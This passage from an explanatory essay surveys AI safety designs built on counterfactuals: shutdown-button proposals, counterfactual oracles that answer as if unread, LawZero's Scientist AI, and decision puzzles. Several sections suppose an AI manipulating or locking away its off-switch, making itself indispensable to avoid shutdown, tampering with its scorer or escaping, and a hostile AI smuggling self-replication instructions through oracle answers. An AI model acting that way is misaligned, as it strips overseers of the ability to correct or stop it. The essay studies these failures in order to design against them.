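The first planner acts as if the button is certain to stay up, and the second as if it is certain to go down. They therefore agree that the first will take control if the button stays up and the second if it goes down, and each thinks it gives up nothing by doing so. Until then, either can veto any action it considers worse than the default. For example, the second planner would normally veto a successor that ignored the button.

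The interventions are essential here. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) analysed a similar bargain without them. Wentworth replied that the interventions were the main missing piece, because they remove the incentive to manipulate the button.

An example from the discussion of the proposal shows the difference. Suppose three cases are equally likely. In the first, somebody presses the button, and in the second, nobody does; u and v are both 0 in these two cases. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, u is 6, and v is −6. The planners must decide what to do with the button in the third case.

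| Action in the third case | u given no press | v given a press | u with the button set to up | v with the button set to down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it up | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the planners condition on the button, both prefer to leave it up, because that moves the third case into the first planner's average and out of the second's. They therefore agree to manipulate the button. If they intervene instead, all three cases stay in both averages, and neither planner has a preference about the button. The commenter who proposed the example as an objection accepted that it assumed conditioning.

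Other objections are harder to answer. The AI will bet that the button's position has nothing to do with what people want, just as Taylor's AI does. One suggested fix is to add a third planner, which has accurate beliefs and profits from the others' mistakes, but its proposer didn't know whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

Neither planner believes that people affect the button, so neither has a reason to let people reach it. Both depend heavily on reading its position correctly, so they might lock it in a vault where no one can block their view of it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their design doesn't try to keep the button or its operators in working order.

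The default action is also hard to choose. If the default is to do nothing, a planner whose goal is shutdown may accept it and veto everything else. For a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell add a planner for each possible press time. A commenter worried that the planner expecting an early shutdown would veto every long-term investment. Wentworth replied that this depends on the shutdown utility function, which doesn't have to count the paperclips lost by investing.

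### Obedience as a causal concept

Carey and Everitt start from the result they want instead of a mechanism. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, so it would shut down if somebody asked.
- It keeps people vigilant, so they ask whenever they should.
- It is cautious, so shutting it down would leave people no worse off on average than some neutral level.

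Such an agent provably leaves people at or above the neutral level on average. The third condition is needed because without it, an agent could make itself indispensable. For example, if the agent ran a hospital's only ventilators, a vigilant person might never ask it to shut down, however badly it behaved.

The definition of obedience uses an intervention: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. Without the "do", an agent could count as obedient by making sure that it never received a request. The intervention tests what the agent would do if a request arrived anyway.

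Carey and Everitt also consider what would happen if people's preferences changed. Suppose an AI manipulates somebody into making the wrong request, works out what they really want and does that instead. This may turn out well for now, but the AI would still disobey if the person came to care mainly about having their requests followed. They prove that an agent is obedient and keeps people vigilant if and only if it does at least as well as shutting down after every change in preferences that leaves people vigilant.

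Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises reward subject to the three conditions. But vigilance and caution depend on people's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could just tell the AI to maximise it. They acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. They conclude that an AI will need a causal model to be reliably shutdown instructable. The AI would have to know this model, but its designers might still be unable to read it.

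### How much causal knowledge the alternatives use

Taylor's three-sided die imitates an intervention, as she noted herself. It does physically what Holtman does on a diagram.

Calling an event unriggable also involves a causal claim. The definition compares the event's expected probability under every pair of policies, but an agent follows only one, so we can't learn from its records what would have happened under the others. The comparison also has to be causal to give sensible answers. Suppose engineers tossed a coin yesterday and installed a bold policy if it landed heads and a cautious one if it landed tails. Bold behaviour is then perfect evidence of heads, but no agent can change the toss by acting boldly. The toss counts as unriggable only if the definition compares what would happen if the agent followed each policy, rather than what we could infer about the toss from knowing the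 agent's policy.

The default-policy formula follows Pearl's three steps, so it needs a model of where the default would have led. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman concede in *Counterfactual control incentives* that a counterfactual about the AI's own policy may not be independent of the other things the AI is considering. The corrected-probability method must estimate each action's effect before subtracting it. The nearest-world ranking that a computer can check starts from a list of causal rules. Only direct conditioning uses no causal information, which is why the lottery scheme defeats it.

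The successful alternatives therefore avoid causal graphs but still need causal assumptions. Avoiding the graphs is a considerable advantage, because even without loops there are 25 possible graphs for three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. The designer of a random event doesn't have to choose among them, but does have to assume that the event is independent of the AI's actions and of everything else that affects the outcome, and that it affects the outcome only by moving the button. A physicist could defend the independence of a quantum measurement without knowing whether gang membership leads to brawls or brawls lead to gang membership.

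The drawback is that each random event can be used to define only one counterfactual. The die can be used to define what would happen if the button stuck, but not what would happen if people trusted the AI. A correct causal model can be used for both. Holtman's designs are a compromise, since they specify a few causal arrows around one signal and leave the rest to machine learning. The choice between Holtman's approach and Armstrong's depends partly on whether one is more worried that the AI might tamper with the random device or that the causal diagram might be wrong.

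### Combinations that never occur

*Counterfactual control incentives* argues that data may not reveal whether the causal diagram is wrong. It examines a method from Carey and colleagues for stopping a recommendation system from changing users' opinions to get more clicks. The method rewards the system for the clicks it would have got if users' opinions had stayed the same.

Armstrong and Gorman apply this to a mobile game that sells weapons, including a longsword and an expensive mace that are equally good. The AI can match new players against a strong opponent who uses either one. Players who lose to a mace start to overrate maces, but they also learn how to fight with one. The designers reward the AI for what players would have bought with their original opinion of the weapons and everything else unchanged.

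But the AI never sees a player who has learned to use a mace without overrating it, so at least two models fit all its data equally well. In one, players buy the weapon they rate most highly for its price. If the AI learns this model, it predicts that these players would buy the cheaper longsword, and the method works. In the other, players buy the weapon they know how to use. The AI would then predict that they would buy the mace, and it would keep matching players against maces as if the designers had changed nothing.

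A few real examples might not help. If the only players who learned to use maces without overrating them were artists who liked how maces look, the AI would base its treatment of everyone on those artists. A random future event avoids this problem because it is unrelated to anything in the present, including players' opinions and skills.

A co-author of the original method replied that it removes only the AI's reason to change opinions as a means to more clicks, and doesn't guarantee that opinions will stay the same. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater, because the AI can behave exactly as if it were trying to manipulate people. His example supports this, but an experiment could show which model of the players is right. The company could teach some players to use maces without first beating them with one, then see what they buy.

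### What a language model would have answered

Even unlimited experiments can't settle some counterfactuals, as with the pill where half of the patients who take it recover and so do half of those who don't. Recent work on language models provides another example. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate program called a sampler uses random numbers to pick one.

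Suppose a model answers "yes" to prompt A in 40% of runs and to prompt B in 50%. Today somebody entered prompt A and the model answered "yes". Would it have answered "yes" to prompt B? Here are two samplers that each draw a random number between 0 and 1:

| Number drawn | Share of runs | Sampler 1: answer to A | Sampler 1: answer to B | Sampler 2: answer to A | Sampler 2: answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
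| Below 0.4 | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10% | No | Yes | No | No |
| Above 0.5 | 50% | No | No | No | Yes |

Both samplers produce "yes" 40% of the time for A and 50% of the time for B, so no number of separate runs could distinguish them. But today's "yes" means the number was below 0.4, so the model would certainly have answered "yes" to B with the first sampler and "no" with the second.

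The example is adapted from Beckers's *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, which criticises two methods for generating such counterfactuals. One comes from Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Their sampler adds a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. To find out what the model would have written after a different beginning, they change the beginning and rerun the model with the same random numbers.

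In one test, a model wrote a sad story about a Captain Lyra. With her name changed to Maeve and the same random numbers, the model wrote the same next sentence word for word, but the story eventually turned into a happy one. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes the other method, which uses the same kind of sampler but infers the random numbers from the text the model produced.

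These samplers keep the original token unless the change makes some other token relatively more likely. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this always favours the token the model actually produced. Beckers gives an extreme case in which a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, whichever of two prompts it gets. If it picked 1 for the first prompt, the rule implies that it would certainly have picked 1 for the second, even though running the model on the second prompt has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving 1.

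Beckers's alternative is to run the model on the other prompt. This treats each token as a truly random draw, so today's answer to A provides no information about B, and the chance of a "yes" is 50%. A computer's random numbers actually come from a deterministic program, which may start from the time on the clock. But if we took that literally, the answer would depend on whether we also imagine asking on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, which is hardly ever what anyone wants to know. Beckers accepts that staying close to the original text is useful for some purposes, but not for finding small changes to a prompt that would have produced a very different answer.

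Chatzi and colleagues had already acknowledged that the counterfactual is undetermined without assumptions about the sampler, and that their choice may not suit every use. But if a system runs their sampler, the stored random numbers determine an answer. Beckers objects that installing a new sampler changes the model, so the answer is about a different system.

Beckers's rule reduces a counterfactual to an ordinary conditional probability, as Armstrong hoped to do with random events. The rule still relies on a causal model, in which a user sets the prompt from outside and the sampler makes a fresh draw for every token. As with Armstrong's random events, the reduction depends mainly on independence, in this case the independence of each draw from the prompt and from the other draws.

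The dispute doesn't affect the off-switch designs, because they compare plans by the average result of setting the button, and two samplers with the same output probabilities give the same averages. It matters for methods for answering questions about a particular occasion, such as the default-policy method, whose answer about a guest's wristband depended on how the designer modelled a spot check. It would also matter to an investigator who wanted to know whether a different prompt would have prevented an accident.

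A designer can sometimes settle such questions in advance. Holtman distinguishes causal models used as theories, which observations can disprove, from those used as specifications, which a system has to satisfy. A company can't tell from old transcripts which sampler its model used, but it can install a particular sampler and record every random number, though it can't do the same for the people who use the model.

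## Predictors that answer as if the answer will not be read

The random-event method is most developed for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle's answers can still change the world through the people who read them, so the random event stops people from reading an answer.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run this month. If a trusted oracle publishes a forecast of 50% or more, depositors panic and the chance rises to 95%. Lower forecasts have no effect. A published forecast of either 10% or 95% would therefore be accurate.

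A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between it and the result, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. A lower score is better.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

An oracle that chooses the forecast with the lowest average penalty will publish 95% and cause the run, because an almost certain run is easier to predict than one that might happen.

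Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where making a prediction can change reality. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) cites a much earlier account of the problem in economics, Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, which argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong.

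In some cases, no forecast is right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If a forecast puts the chance of many cases above 50%, policymakers introduce social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many. No forecast is right here because the policymakers' response changes suddenly at 50%. If the chance of many cases changed smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast would be right.

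*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that one can always find forecasts that pass strict tests of calibration (events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, for instance), even when the forecasts influence outcomes. But these forecasts may still be useless, explaining none of the differences between cases. A lender might predict a 50% chance of default for every applicant, charge them all so much that half default, and never learn who was a good risk.

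An oracle can end up influencing people even if its developers never reward it for doing so. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a system might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. It might also learn to pursue accuracy by training on historical data, where its answers couldn't affect anything, and keep pursuing it once they can.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider a more hopeful possibility, an oracle that just reports the probabilities it has estimated and has no preference between 10% and 95% for the bank. They think training may well produce this kind of oracle, because maximising a score takes an extra calculation that doesn't improve performance on the training data. But something still has to determine which of the two accurate forecasts the oracle gives.

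### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle has no reason to cause the run. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer to a machine that no person can look inside.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer before anyone reads it. This "erasure event" might happen 1% of the time.
3. After an erasure, the machine waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically.
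4. If there is no erasure, people read the answer and the oracle's score is zero, however accurate the answer was.

If E is the erasure event and ε its probability, the expected score of an answer a is

ε × E[accuracy of a | E] + (1 − ε) × 0.

Only the first term matters, and it covers the cases where the answer is erased before anyone reads it, so the answer can't change the outcome. The best answer is therefore P(run | E), which is 10%. If the oracle answered 95% instead, its average penalty after an erasure would rise from 0.09 to 0.81. The panic that the answer would cause in the other 99% of cases doesn't affect the score. This is another case of effective disbelief, because the oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer, even though it can still assign a high probability to people reading it.

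*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as a "twin network", a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the score depends only on the other. No path runs from the answer through its readers to the score, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them.

Holtman proposes a version in which the erasures happen only in the planning world, so users receive every answer. The drawback, as usual with his approach, is that the oracle needs a model that correctly represents what would happen without the answer, because there are no real erasures to provide examples.

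### When the answer describes the wrong world

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to cause a bank run, but its forecast can still cause one. Suppose a weaker bank has a 60% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle answers 60%, depositors read this and panic, and the chance rises to 95%.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes this objection in general terms. Someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the assumption that they never learn it is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the oracle has described a world they aren't in. The paper would rather ask what will happen once somebody has read the answer. For an event B and background conditions A, it looks for a forecast p such that

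P(B | A, answer = p) = p.

This brings back the original difficulty, because several values of p may satisfy the equation and, according to the paper, choosing among them is an act. The paper's title refers to its alternative, an oracle that reports a set of values.

How much the objection matters depends on who is asking. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to turn out false. A regulator, for example, needs to know what would happen without a warning. If told that the weaker bank has a 60% chance of a run, the regulator can guarantee its deposits. But a newspaper editor may want to know whether printing the forecast would cause a panic, and the counterfactual oracle can't answer that. The oracle also can't learn from questions whose answers nobody can check. To learn from a question about 2050, it would have to keep an erased answer sealed until 2050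 and then score it.

Another approach is to make the forecast conditional on how people respond. In the Covid-19 example, the chance of many cases is 0 with social distancing and 1 without it, whatever the forecast was. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls such a target "forecast-invariant". If Y is the outcome, A the response and F the forecast, this means that

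P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

The equation holds only if the forecast has no other way to affect the outcome. Even if a forecast for the weaker bank were conditional on the regulator guaranteeing its deposits, depositors who didn't trust the guarantee might still react to the forecast.

### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Armstrong and O'Rorke describe an agent that already maximises its score, but developers have to produce an oracle by training. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) explains how the design applies to machine learning. An "erasure" means that developers have randomly selected a question for training. An isolated program keeps the answer until the outcome is known, compares the two and adjusts the oracle to reduce the error. People read the answers to all other questions, and the oracle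 learns nothing from those outcomes.

Suppose the oracle first answers 95% for banks like the first one. Depositors panic whenever they read this, and 95% of those banks have a run, which seems to confirm the forecast. But none of these cases enter the training data. In the sealed cases, only 10% of the banks have a run, so training moves the oracle's answer down to 10%.

The random selection has to come after the oracle answers. Paul Christiano made the same point about systems that learn from human labels in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If any case might become a training case and the system can't predict which, it can't behave well only on training cases. His proposal to have a machine occasionally consult a person relies on the same idea.

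During training, a learning algorithm may treat a long series of the zero scores in Armstrong and O'Rorke's version as evidence that the answers were bad. Skipping the update whenever people read the answer avoids this. Learning will still be slow if erasures are rare. At 100 questions a day and a 1% erasure rate, the oracle gets one new training example a day on average. A developer would probably train it on historical data first, then use erasures to keep it up to date.

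The method doesn't need a score or a utility function at all. After Christiano asked whether it did, Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, described a version for a system that only predicts the next item in a series of observations. Whenever the machine erases a prediction, it adds a special message, e, to the record. The system always gives the best prediction for the next observation, o, assuming that e comes next in the record. If no information about the prediction leaks out, then for any history h and any two predictions p and p′,

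P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′).

Because the predictor answers as if no one will read its answer, its prediction doesn't have to account for its own effects. Armstrong argues that this makes the prediction easier to interpret than an ordinary forecast, because finding a forecast that comes true after people read it requires a very good understanding of how they will react.

He also suggests comparing the system's predictions with and without e to measure how much a prediction could manipulate people. A gap between 95% and 10% would be a clear warning about the first bank. But the system might also answer 10% without e, since that forecast is accurate too. The gap would then be zero, even though a different forecast could start a run.

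### Several oracles at once

An erasure hides only one oracle's answer. A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that if several groups build counterfactual oracles, each with its own random device, the oracles can learn from the effects of one another's answers. Rubi and Johannes give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own oracle about semiconductor prices.

The bank shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are two oracles, each with a 1% chance of erasure, and depositors panic if either publishes a forecast of 50% or more. If the second oracle predicts a run, its forecast will be public in 99% of the cases where the first oracle's answer is erased. The chance of a run in the cases that count for the first oracle is then

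0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 10% = 94.15%.

Its best answer is therefore about 94%, and the same calculation applies to the second oracle. Each gives the most accurate answer it can, and together they cause the run. They would also be accurate if both answered 10%, so a pair of counterfactual oracles has the same problem as a single ordinary one.

The groups could solve this by using one random device that erases both answers together, but rival companies would have to agree to it and include every other forecaster that people trust.

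A single oracle can have the same problem if users ask again. Rubi and Johannes expect people whose answer is erased to rephrase the question. If they read the second answer and act on it, the oracle influences the outcome used to score the first. Designers could make one draw for a whole topic and refuse to answer any question about it after an erasure. They would then have to decide which questions belong to the same topic, and an answer about one bank may reveal a good deal about another.

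The oracle could instead predict a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want an answer, so they would probably build another oracle and ask it. The prediction would then depend on what the second oracle would say, which may depend on a third. Rubi and Johannes consider a world where nobody can build oracles, but that world would differ so much from ours that some answers would be useless. They suggest such an oracle might still produce good research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. A random device can hide an answer but can't make oracles impossible, so no one knows how to train an oracle to predict this world.

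Another proposal is to imagine replacing the oracle with a simpler one that always gives the same fixed probabilities. The real oracle would then predict what would happen if people read those probabilities. This keeps the imagined world close to ours and prevents an endless chain of oracles. However, the designer has to choose the fixed probabilities. In the bank example, a careless choice of 50% would make the oracle predict a panic.

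### Answers written by a hostile system

Random erasures ensure that the oracle's answer doesn't influence the outcome it predicts, but something dangerous may still influence that outcome. For example, Wei Dai notes that a hostile agent, such as an AI with harmful goals, may take control of the oracle's training data in the future.

Suppose researchers ask an oracle to predict the text of the best paper on some problem a year from now. In one possible future, the machine erases the answer, and a hostile AI comes to power during the year and replaces the paper in the record with instructions that would lead anyone who followed them to build a copy of the AI. An oracle that predicts this future accurately will produce those instructions, and in the 99% of cases without an erasure, researchers will read them today.

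The hostile AI would gain nothing in its own world by doing this, so it would have to care about what happens in a world where the erasure never took place. An AI might or might not care about that. If it did, its message might even be passed back over decades. An oracle in 2050 could predict the hostile AI's message, an oracle in 2049 could predict the 2050 oracle's answer, and so on back to the present.

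A partial remedy is to stop using oracles after any erasure until the period covered by the erased answer has passed. The futures that the oracle predicts then contain no later oracles that could pass a message back. The lost time is moderate for short-range questions. If people ask one 30-day question a day and the erasure rate is 1%, they will get about 100 days of use for every 30-day pause, so the oracle is available about 77% of the time. Insurance could compensate users for the pauses. But pausing does not protect against a hostile system that arises within the 30 days.

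Short answers offer more protection. Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts how much information each answer can contain. A forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, far too few to hold instructions for building an AI. A false forecast could still do damage, but this oracle would be much less useful to a hostile system than an oracle that writes research papers.

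### What training leaves open

Rubi and Johannes's main argument is that training may not determine which counterfactual an oracle learns. Suppose a developer trains an oracle entirely on historical data, in which nobody read its answers. An oracle that predicts what will actually happen and one that predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer would perform equally well on this data. Their answers would differ only once people started reading them.

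Random erasures distinguish these two oracles. The first expects people to read its answer, so it may say 95% for the bank, and it scores badly whenever the machine erases that answer. Erasures would not reveal other differences, such as whether an oracle's objective covers questions beyond the current one. An oracle that maximizes total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, and one that minimizes total error would benefit if people stopped asking. Either could use its answers to bring this about, even if every question concerned a world in which nobody read them. Rubi and Johannes compare an oracle that predicts an imaginary world but still has goals in the real one to a person who, when asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, picks the answer that will impress their friends.

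Commenters on Wei Dai's post discussed how likely training is to produce such an oracle. One imagined an algorithm that scrambles a network after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. Over time, the surviving networks would be those that make their own future tasks easy. The commenter later accepted that this doesn't apply to gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a network to do better on the current example and so would normally correct a network that gave up accuracy now for easier questions later. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that training might still produce a far-sighted system if such systems are simpler or easier to find.

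Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle concerned only with the current question is the more likely result, but that there is no reliable way to ensure or test for this. They add that even such an oracle could be dangerous if it treats its choices as evidence of what its copies will do. It might give a slightly worse answer now because it expects its copies to do the same, which would make its own question easier.

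Alex Turner, another researcher, objected that a physical machine calculates the score, so a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with it. Wei Dai first answered that a program that just measures the distance between two numbers is hard to attack. He then realised that an oracle whose goal was to reduce the true error could also do so by escaping and changing the outcome. Designers want a system that minimises its error while ignoring any influence it has on the outcome, and Dai considered this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to produce. The random erasure removes only the influence that runs through readers, not influence through a flaw in the machine.

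Designers could instead try to make the oracle unaware that it exists or that anyone reads its answers. Rubi and Johannes consider this safer, because an oracle that doesn't know it can affect the world has no reason to try. But it would be much harder to build, since designers would have to find and remove this knowledge inside the network, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the oracle couldn't work it out. One commenter preferred to give the AI unusual goals, arguing that any design that damages an AI's understanding makes failure more likely.

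### Describing the situation in a prompt

Training with erasures is slow and expensive, and large language models already predict text about almost any situation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) therefore considers asking a trained model to predict a world in which nobody sees its predictions. The designer describes that world in the prompt, and the model continues the text.

Having a model answer as if nobody will read its answer is closer to direct conditioning than to the counterfactual oracle. A model's predictions might go unread because the company has gone bankrupt or the model has been found to be dangerous, and the model's answer will reflect those possibilities. The paper's preferred alternative is to describe a world in which people have committed to letting a true random number generator decide whether they look, so that an unread prediction is evidence only of what the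 generator produced.

But a prompt can't make the number random. The model receives only text, and the same text could come from a world where the generator is rigged. A counterfactual oracle's designers can install and inspect a real device, but the model has to estimate how likely the described device is to work. The paper also calls for the imagined world to contain no other predictive models that people listen to, for the same reason that two counterfactual oracles can cause a bank run. It eventually concludes that the world should contain no powerful AI systems at all.

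*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users can ask for the probability of an event assuming that the AI's output has no effect, for instance because somebody deletes the output immediately.

The assumption can be false as long as it is consistent with the data. If it has a probability of zero, every answer fits the training objective equally well. Suppose the training data include detailed reports of a market crash that followed one of the AI's forecasts. If a user asks about this year's share prices on the assumption that no forecast has ever affected the market, that assumption contradicts the data, so training no longer determines the answer. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system with a hidden goal could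 use this freedom to choose answers for their effects.

The proposal adds two safeguards to the assumption that the answer will not be read. First, a second copy of the AI checks whether releasing the first copy's answer might cause harm. It can block the answer but can't change it, so it could stop the 60% forecast that would set off a run at the weaker bank. Second, the AI keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a long-term plan to develop.

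### Asking about every possible answer

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, describes asking what the probability of an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, q, and repeating this for different values of q. This replaces the assumption that nobody reads the answer. The system doesn't have to believe that it will give any of these answers.

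The results for the weaker bank would be:

| If the published answer were | The chance of a run would be |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 60% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% |

A regulator learns much more from this than from the single figure of 60%, including that publishing that figure would be a mistake. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

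Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the questions using Pearl's interventions, so an answer of 95% isn't evidence that the oracle has found a hole in the bank's accounts. Setting the answer can change what the predictor expects to happen afterwards, but nothing about the past. An answer is then consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

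where Q is the predictor's probability for a statement y, given the context x. For the first bank, both 10% and 95% are consistent. For the weaker bank, only 95% is. In the Covid-19 example, nothing is consistent, and the system may release the answer that comes closest. That would be 50%, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points.

Ordinary program code that people can inspect, not the predictor, chooses between consistent answers using explicit rules. One rule that Fornasiere and colleagues suggest is to pick the answer that leaves the most uncertainty about the future, so that the choice doesn't depend on its consequences. For the first bank, the rule picks 10%, which leaves more uncertainty than 95%. But if a panic raised the chance of a run only to 80%, the rule would pick 80% and cause the panic. Bengio and colleagues' later design allows the code to prefer the safer answer, which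 seems wiser here, although somebody then has to specify what counts as safe.

The code can also withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with releasing nothing. For the weaker bank, releasing the only consistent answer would raise the odds of a run from 1.5:1 to 19:1, a nearly 13-fold increase. A sensible threshold would presumably block this. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of success, but withholds this prediction because it estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would lead to serious harm.

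### Training without a stake in the outcome

A counterfactual oracle learns only from outcomes that its answers couldn't affect. LawZero's predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after it gives an answer can affect its current training. Its developers also aren't allowed to choose between versions by comparing their accuracy after release, since this could favour a version that makes the world easier to predict. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. The footballer can be sure of being right by predicting a defeat and losing on purpose.

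The requirement, which LawZero calls "consequence-invariance", removes the direct reward for influencing people. It doesn't prove that training will never produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore derive a limit on the chance of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R measures how rare dangerous predictors are before training starts. If all possible predictors are sorted into bands by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, weighted by the probabilities that hold before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

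Those figures are only illustrative, and the limit's usefulness depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a disaster would require a predictor to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many separate answers. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that would favour such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a number. The limit also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it applies only to a single predictor. They leave for later whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact, which is the situation in which counterfactual oracles can together cause a run.

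The paper supports its design with proofs and informal arguments and leaves experiments to future work, though it suggests some. For example, to check that the predictor distinguishes facts from claims, researchers could ask for the probability that a statement is true, then for the probability that a particular person would make it, and see whether the answers differ as they should. They could also rephrase or translate a question to see whether the answer stays the same.

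The predictor's answers about its own influence will be harder to check. After a real erasure, anyone can compare the hidden forecast with what happened. But if the predictor says that publishing a forecast of 95% would cause a bank run, the only direct test is to publish it. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the training data. A predictor could learn from these how forecasts affect people in general, but real depositors may not react like the participants in an exercise.

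## Counterfactuals about the AI's own choices

An agent has to work out what would happen if it took each of its options, although it will take only one. A random event could define these counterfactuals too. A random device would occasionally override the agent and pick its action, and the agent would judge each option by what happens in the cases where the device picks it.

Armstrong meant his 2015 proposal only for events other than the AI's own choices. Nate Soares and Paul Christiano read it as applying to those choices when they said it amounted to causal decision theory. Christiano had already posted an implementation of that theory based on the same idea.

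But an agent that uses the method for its off-switch still needs a way to evaluate its own actions. The formulas for indifferent agents all use the probabilities that hold if the agent takes action *a*, but don't specify how to calculate them.

### Newcomb's problem

In Pearl's notation, causal decision theory evaluates an option using do(action), while evidential decision theory conditions on the action. The two usually favour the same option. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a puzzle, invented by the physicist William Newcomb in 1960, in which they differ.

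You can take only a blue box, or both the blue box and a transparent box containing £1,000. Last night, a demon scanned your brain and predicted your choice. It put £1,000,000 in the blue box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Its past predictions have almost always been right.

| Choice | Blue box contains £1,000,000 | Blue box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
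| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

If you are 95% confident that the demon predicted your choice correctly, conditioning on that choice gives an expected payoff of £950,000 for taking one box and £51,000 for taking both, so an evidential agent takes one. A causal agent takes both, because the demon has already either filled the blue box or left it empty, and taking the other box adds £1,000 either way.

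Now suppose that once in a million decisions, a quantum device inside an agent ignores what the agent decided and tosses a coin to choose for it. The demon can predict the agent but not the device. If the blue box has a probability p of containing the money, the options score as follows in the cases where the device takes over:

one box: p × £1,000,000

both boxes: p × £1,000,000 + £1,000

p is the same on both lines because the demon couldn't take the coin into account. An agent that conditions on the device having chosen therefore takes both boxes, as Soares said it would. The demon will have predicted this, so the agent nearly always leaves with £1,000.

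If the demon could foresee the coin, the blue box would contain the money whenever the coin picked one box, so the agent would take one box instead. Conditioning on the random event therefore reproduces causal decision theory only if the event is independent of other people's predictions and of everything else that affects the outcome.

### Playing against a copy

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses a game in which two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

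In a prisoner's dilemma between identical deterministic agents, both must make the same choice, so an agent's payoff is 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting. An intervention changes one agent's move and leaves the other's unchanged. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. An agent that evaluates its choices as interventions therefore defects whatever p is, its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

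In his exchange with Armstrong, Soares asked whether an agent that imagines defecting should imagine its copy defecting too, or hold the copy's move fixed. A random device gives an answer, but the answer depends on how the designer installs it:

| Device | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own, independent of the other | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| Both agents share one, which gives them the same move | 2 | 1 |

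The two agents cooperate if they share a randomization device, but both defect if they have separate devices, because a random deviation by one then provides no information about the other's move. Similarly, two counterfactual oracles can together cause a bank run if each has its own erasure device, but not if one device erases both answers.

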